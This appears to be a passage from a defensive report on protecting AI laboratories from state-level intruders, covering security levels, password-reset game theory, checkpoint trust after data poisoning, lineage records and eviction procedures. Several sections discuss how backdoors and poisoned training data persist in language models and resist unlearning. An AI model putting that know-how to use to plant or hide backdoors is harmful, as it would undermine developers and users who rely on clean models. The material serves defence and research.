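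Other experts believed that SL3 would be enough against everyone, which seems hard to defend given how many attack vectors RAND considers feasible for states but not for criminals. The pessimists' view is more credible, but it doesn't make strong security pointless. Even if a handful of top-priority operations would still succeed, stopping the hundred or more ordinary operations a leading state can run each year would be a large gain. Forcing a state to spend years and perhaps its best secret tools on one laboratory might also persuade it to choose another target.

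This suggests that SL4 may be a better near-term goal than SL5, although the two overlap. A laboratory that waits until it reaches SL4 to start planning for SL5 would miss the deadlines for chips and buildings. RAND recommends completing each level before investing in the next, but says a laboratory in a hurry should start early on measures with long lead times.

Many advocates of SL5 think companies will need government help to reach it. A private employer can interview an applicant's former colleagues, but it can't search intelligence files for the applicant's contacts with a foreign service. It also isn't allowed to use encryption devices reserved for government work. An intelligence agency might know that a supplier is compromised but not be free to tell anyone. Thiergart and colleagues suggest classified contracts, information-sharing arrangements or new legal powers.

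Government vetting would also have drawbacks. Leading laboratories employ many researchers from abroad, and rules designed for US clearances could exclude people they need. The draft leaves open how to screen non-US citizens and staff in foreign offices, and whether laws in states such as California and Illinois would allow the proposed monitoring. Officials with close access to a laboratory's work might also want a say in what it builds, which some employees would resist.

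Someone also has to check that the measures exist. Under the draft, a company's own chief security officer or site manager would certify its secure rooms, and Thiergart and colleagues themselves ask whether that provides meaningful assurance. A separate RAND study of safety regimes in the nuclear, chemical and health-care industries found that these regimes need capable institutions, clear requirements, verification and enforcement. The SL5 draft supplies many of the requirements, but no inspector checks compliance and there are no penalties for breaches.

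Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the models and the physical infrastructure they run on. The accompanying voluntary code calls for companies to plan for insiders and non-state outside attackers, which is close to SL3. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they secure unreleased weights. Neither law sets a particular RAND level, so a company could comply with both and still be far from ready for an OC4 attack.

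## The FlipIt game: how often to reset, and what a reset cannot repair

A laboratory can remove intruders it has never noticed by replacing passwords and rebuilding machines at intervals. Each reset costs money and interrupts work, so the laboratory has to decide how often to do it. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) models this choice as a game in which a defender and an attacker compete for one resource, such as a password, a server or a whole network.

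Either player can seize the resource at any time by making a move. Neither can find out who holds it without moving, so a defender who changes a password that nobody had stolen has wasted a move but could not have known that beforehand. Each player's score is the share of time they control the resource, minus a fixed deduction for each move.

### When a break-in stops paying

Suppose the defender resets *a* times a day and the attacker breaks in *b* times a day. Both move at regular intervals but start at random times, so neither can predict the other's next move. Each break-in costs the attacker as much as *k* days of control are worth.

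If *b* is no greater than *a*, at most one break-in falls between two resets, and the chance that one does is *b*/*a*. It is equally likely to come at any point in the interval, so on average the attacker keeps control for half the interval. The attacker therefore has control for *b*/(2*a*) of the time and pays *kb* for it, which leaves a net gain of

*b*/(2*a*) − *kb* = *b*(1/(2*a*) − *k*)

The part in brackets is negative once *a* exceeds 1/(2*k*), so attacking at any rate is then a net loss for the attacker. With *k* at 20, resetting more often than every 40 days is enough. Under a 30-day schedule, for example, a break-in takes effort worth 20 days of control and gains 15 days on average. Breaking in more often than the defender resets doesn't help, because many of the extra break-ins hit a resource the attacker already holds.

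Frequent resets are practical only if each one uses up little value. If a reset uses up the value of two days of control, resetting every 40 days takes 5% of the resource's value. If it uses up the value of 30 days, the same schedule takes 75%. When both sides choose their best rates, the side whose moves use up more value gets no net benefit. Van Dijk and colleagues therefore recommend reducing the time and effort each reset takes, for instance by running work on virtual machines that staff can quickly restore from a clean copy.

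### An intruder who learns the schedule

The 40-day result holds only if the intruder can't find out when the resets happen. Someone with a stolen password learns of a change as soon as the password stops working, and after a few changes at fixed intervals can predict the next one. *QFlip* (2019), a later paper on *FlipIt*, describes a player that learns when to move by reinforcement learning.

An intruder who knows the reset dates will break in just after each reset and keep control until the next. Each break-in then gives the intruder the whole interval instead of half of it, so the defender has to reset more often than every 20 days to make break-ins unprofitable. On any slower fixed schedule, the defender spends effort on every reset and has almost no time in control. *Defending Against the Unknown Enemy* (Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues) criticises the common rule of changing passwords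 every 90 days for this reason and recommends random intervals.

In the random scheme that van Dijk and colleagues analysed most fully, a reset is equally likely at every moment, however long ago the last one was. Knowing the date of the last reset then says nothing about the next. An attacker who breaks in every *d* days has a net gain of

(1 − e^(−*ad*))/(*ad*) − *k*/*d*

where *a* is now the average reset rate. If resets come every 30 days on average and *k* is 20, the attacker does best by breaking in about every 69 days. The table shows how much of the time the defender has control if the attacker always chooses the most profitable rate.

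| Average time between resets | Fixed interval, dates unknown to the attacker | Fixed interval, dates known | Random intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 41% | Almost none | 42% |
| 30 days | 100% | Almost none | 61% |
| 15 days | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Even with random timing, a defender must still reset every 20 days on average to completely deter an informed attacker. Random timing mainly helps a defender who can't reset that often. In simulations, van Dijk and colleagues improved the defender's score by another 15% to 140% by adding a fixed minimum wait after each reset, which lets both sides move less often.

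### Estimating the cost of a break-in

Bowers and colleagues consider an intruder who can steal all 10,000 of a company's access keys for $10,000. Each key gives access to documents worth $4 a year to the intruder, so the theft pays for itself after three months. The company should therefore replace its keys at least every three months, or every six if the intruder can't learn the schedule. At $1 per replacement, replacing a key every three months costs $4 a year, far less than the $200 a year that a stolen key would cost the company.

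These figures are illustrative, and the required rate of key replacement rises in proportion to the value of the access. If a foreign state valued the documents a hundred times as highly, the company would have to replace its keys about every 22 hours.

Breaking in can also take less effort after the first time. An intruder who has left a second way in might need an hour of work to return instead of 20 days. *FlipThem* (Laszka, Horvath and colleagues, 2014) extended the game to several resources because real systems rarely have only one. Some later versions don't do this, such as *BG-FlipIn* (2025), which adds insiders but still assumes that nobody can control only part of the resource. A laboratory that changes its passwords on Monday and rebuilds its servers on Thursday may fail to remove an intruder who controls both, because the intruder can get the new passwords from the servers before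 Thursday.

A bigger limitation for AI developers is that the game rewards players for time in control. Van Dijk and colleagues apply it to intruders who want lasting control of a network, not those on a "one-time mission". Stealing weights is a one-time mission, because an intruder who copies them before a reset still has them afterwards. An afternoon of write access just before a training run could also be more useful to someone poisoning a model than a year of access after it. Frequent resets can still interrupt either attack, but the 40-day calculation doesn't show how often they would do so.

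### Which checkpoint to trust

Every move in FlipIt restores control completely. Van Dijk and colleagues also suggest a version in which repairs that take less effort sometimes fail: patching a machine doesn't remove an intruder who used an unknown flaw, but reinstalling its software does. In a machine learning pipeline, even reinstalling everything can fail. New passwords and rebuilt servers don't remove altered training examples, and loading a backdoored checkpoint onto the clean servers restores the backdoor. The laboratory has to return to a checkpoint from before the tampering.

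Suppose a laboratory pretrains a model from day 0 to day 90, fine-tunes it from day 100 to day 120 and releases it on day 130. It keeps a checkpoint from every tenth day of pretraining. On day 185 it discovers an intruder whose oldest known sign-in was on day 65, 120 days earlier. The laboratory deletes its records of changes to data, code and checkpoints after 90 days, so the surviving records start on day 95. From these, it learns that the intruder edited some fine-tuning examples on day 98.

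The laboratory has to repeat the fine-tuning with clean examples. It is harder to decide how much of the pretraining to repeat, because the intruder was inside for its last 25 days and no record of changes survives from that time. The cautious course is to assume the intruder altered something immediately and go back to day 60.

| When access began | Records of changes | Latest checkpoint to trust | Pretraining to repeat |
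|---|---|---|---|
| Day 65 | Complete, with no changes before day 95 | Day 90 | None |
| Day 65 | Missing before day 95 | Day 60 | 30 days |
| Day 25 | Missing before day 95 | Day 20 | 70 days |
| Before day 0 | Missing before day 95 | None | All 90 days |

Keeping the records for 30 more days might have saved the laboratory a month of pretraining. The sign-in on day 65 shows only that the intruder had access by then. Investigators might think there is an 80% chance that access began that day, a 15% chance that it began on day 25, and a 5% chance that it began before the run. Resuming from day 60 would then carry a 20% risk of building on a checkpoint that the intruder could have influenced.

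Going back to day 20 reduces that risk to 5% but means repeating another 40 days. If pretraining costs $1 million a day, the laboratory would pay $40 million to reduce the risk by 15 percentage points, which makes sense only if using a compromised checkpoint would cost it more than about $267 million. The true threshold is probably higher, because an intruder who had access may not have changed anything.

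The intruder had 120 days in which to alter the checkpoint from day 60, so its age alone doesn't make it safe. The laboratory needs either an offline copy or a hash that it recorded at the time and stored out of the intruder's reach. It also has to check the data and code it will use to repeat the training, because a clean checkpoint will learn the backdoor again if the poisoned examples are still in the dataset. Data screened before day 65 can serve as a reference if nobody has altered the reference copy and the intruder's access really began on that day. The laboratory should rescreen everything added later or leave it out.

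### What lineage and verifiable training add

A lineage record lists the data, code and earlier checkpoints used to make a model. It helps a laboratory trace damage from a suspect model to other models. Some of these links are easy to forget, such as when the suspect model wrote training examples for another model or scored its answers during reinforcement learning. If a laboratory has 40 models and complete records show that six depend on the suspect one, it can concentrate on those six instead of having to suspect all 40.

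To make the record hard to rewrite, the laboratory can link its entries in a chain of hashes:

*h*ₜ = *H*(*h*ₜ₋₁, *d*ₜ, *c*ₜ, θₜ)

Here *H* is the hash function, *d*ₜ the data used since the last entry, *c*ₜ the code and θₜ the new checkpoint. Altering an old entry changes every later hash, so the laboratory can detect the alteration by comparing the chain's latest hash with a copy kept elsewhere.

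Storage costs depend on how often the laboratory saves checkpoints. A model with 500 billion parameters needs about 7 terabytes per checkpoint at 14 bytes per parameter, which covers the weights and the optimiser state. At an assumed $20 per terabyte per month, nine checkpoints (63 terabytes) cost about $1,300 a month, and 90 days of hourly checkpoints (about 15,000 terabytes) cost about $300,000 a month. Researchers also have to record every change, including the small dataset fixes they now make by hand.

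A compromised machine can write false lineage records, just as it can sign a compromised release. Verifiable training adds a way to check those records. In its simplest form, defenders repeat parts of the training run on separate machines and compare the checkpoints, as ByteDance's team could have done. However, if they repeat only a random sample of the run, they can easily miss a single change.

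To clear the checkpoint from day 90 completely, the laboratory would have to repeat all the training since day 60, which takes as much computing as replacing the checkpoint. But checking can finish sooner if the laboratory saved a checkpoint every hour, because it can then rerun the 720 hours in any order and many at once, comparing each result with the next saved checkpoint. Ten clusters of the original size would need three days instead of thirty. New training can't be split up this way because each hour starts from the result of the last. Few laboratories have ten spare clusters, though, and rounding differences would complicate the comparison.

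Even a perfect match wouldn't reveal poison in the recorded data. Cryptographers have also developed proofs of training that others can check without repeating the training, but producing one takes far more computing than the training itself, so these proofs aren't yet practical for large models.

### Removing poison without retraining

Editing the effects of the poison out of the finished model would take much less computation than retraining it. Researchers call this machine unlearning, and first developed it so that companies could honour requests to delete personal data. The aim is a model that behaves as if it had never been trained on the deleted examples.

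*Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested eight unlearning methods under conditions that favoured the defender. Each method had a complete list of the poisoned examples and up to 10% of the compute used for the original training. The models were an image classifier and GPT-2, a language model with 355 million parameters. No method removed every kind of poison, and none consistently did as well as retraining without the poisoned examples.

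Some kinds of poison were easier to remove than others. In one test, poison meant to make an image classifier worse at everything reduced its accuracy to 69.6%. Further training on clean data raised accuracy to 86.7%, close to the 89.2% of a retrained model. The same method usually failed against poison aimed at particular images, although the model's general accuracy remained good. A laboratory that relied on ordinary test scores could therefore wrongly conclude that it had repaired the model.

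The usual test for unlearning, which checks whether a model still treats a deleted example as training data, was also misleading. Most of the methods did well on it, but Pawelczyk and colleagues designed a more sensitive test. They added random noise to some training examples, kept a copy of the noise, and then detected traces of it in models that were supposed to have forgotten those examples.

The failures may have two causes, and experiments on simpler models support both. First, poisoned examples shift a model further than the same number of ordinary ones, so undoing the shift takes more computation. Second, they shift it in a direction that clean examples barely affect, so further training on clean data leaves much of the change in place. This may help explain why some backdoors survive later training.

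Outside an experiment, investigators will rarely have a complete list of the poisoned examples. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* found that, with 1% of the training data manipulated, even full retraining failed when the researchers removed only the 80% of manipulated examples they had identified. The new model learned the same behaviour from the remaining examples. This fits the finding that about 250 documents can be enough to poison a language model. If an intruder planted 1,500 documents and investigators found 80% of them, the remaining 300 could still be enough.

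One method, selective synaptic dampening, did better with an incomplete list. It finds the weights that matter much more to the known poison than to the rest of the data, and reduces them. In the same study, it removed one type of backdoor when the researchers knew only 10% of the manipulated examples. It can succeed where retraining fails, presumably because it doesn't train on the remaining poison. In *Potion*, Schoepf and Foster (2024) developed a version that reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%.

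Other work tries to make the list more complete. *Delta-Influence* (2024) traces a model's bad output back to the training examples most responsible for it. Somebody has to see the bad output first, which is unlikely if only the intruder knows the trigger. *MUBox* (2025), a comparison of unlearning methods, again found that results varied greatly with the attack and its settings. One method could no longer preserve the model's accuracy when the number of mislabelled images to forget rose from 2,500 to 5,000.

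These experiments used small models, so they don't settle whether unlearning could repair a large language model. In the example above, 10% of the pretraining would take 9 days, compared with 30 days for retraining from day 60. A laboratory might accept unlearning as a temporary repair for a model with few users, but three weeks is a small saving if the laboratory then can't show that a widely used coding model is clean.

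### Whether to evict the intruder at once

The choice of checkpoint depends on when the intruder arrived, and defenders can easily destroy evidence of that date in the first hours after discovery. For instance, restarting a server erases its memory. TechTarget quotes CISA's warning that hasty repairs can alter evidence and alert the intruder, who may then hide or do more damage. In the example, a rushed rebuild could destroy the only record showing that access began on day 65 rather than day 25, and the laboratory might needlessly repeat 40 days of pretraining.

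Official guidance generally favours finding every foothold before doing anything the intruder can see. NSA and its partner agencies gave this advice in their August 2025 warning about Chinese state-sponsored groups. CISA's detailed *Eviction Guidance for Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* (2021) instructs investigators to first work out which accounts, machines and cloud services the intruder could have reached, and to discuss their plans only through channels outside the compromised systems.

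They then disconnect the network from the internet for three to five days and follow a fixed order. They twice reset the account that Windows networks use to issue login tickets, remove known malware and repair network equipment. Next they remove suspicious login devices, rebuild compromised machines, regain control of administrator accounts, and then replace passwords and other secrets. The order matters because an intruder could steal a new password from a machine not yet cleaned. Finally, the investigators check that the eviction worked. If an intruder this capable has had administrator credentials, CISA considers a full rebuild the safest choice in many cases. CISA's *Eviction Strategies Tool Released* (2025) announced software that helps defenders build such a plan around the techniques a particular intruder used.

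Keeping 10,000 processors idle for five days costs $2.4 million at $2 per processor-hour. That is small compared with the cost of repeating a month of pretraining, so the disruption is a weak reason to skip the full procedure. A stronger objection is that the intruder can keep working while the investigators prepare.

Suppose an intruder has five footholds and investigators have an independent 20% chance of finding each one on any given day. The chance that they have found all five is only 3% after three days, 31% after a week and 80% after two weeks. Immediate eviction would therefore almost certainly leave a way back in, but two weeks is far too long to wait when the intruder is as fast as OpenAI's agents.

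*United States, International Coalition Issue Joint Warning of Increasing PRC-Backed Threat Activity*, the law firm Alston & Bird's summary of the 2025 advice, notes that defenders should balance further searching against the harm the intruder could do in the meantime. For an AI laboratory, the right balance depends mostly on whether it could undo that harm. If someone is copying the weights, the laboratory should cut the connection at once, even if doing so alerts the intruder and leaves a foothold behind, because it can't get the weights back. If the intruder has been reading documents for months, another week of searching will probably allow little additional harm.

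If the intruder has poisoned data, the laboratory has more time to respond, as long as no training run reads that data. The laboratory can postpone the next run or use a verified copy of the data while it continues to watch the intruder. It can also quietly tighten the limit on outbound data. A capable intruder may notice any of these changes, so the laboratory should be ready to disconnect the network at short notice.

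Routine resets at random times make it easier to evict intruders without alerting them first. If a laboratory often rebuilds its machines, one more rebuild won't show that it has discovered anything, whereas the first rebuild in a year probably will. But routine rebuilds erase traces of intruders nobody has noticed yet, so the laboratory should save each machine's logs and a copy of its memory and disk before wiping it, and keep them for at least as long as it expects a patient intruder to stay.
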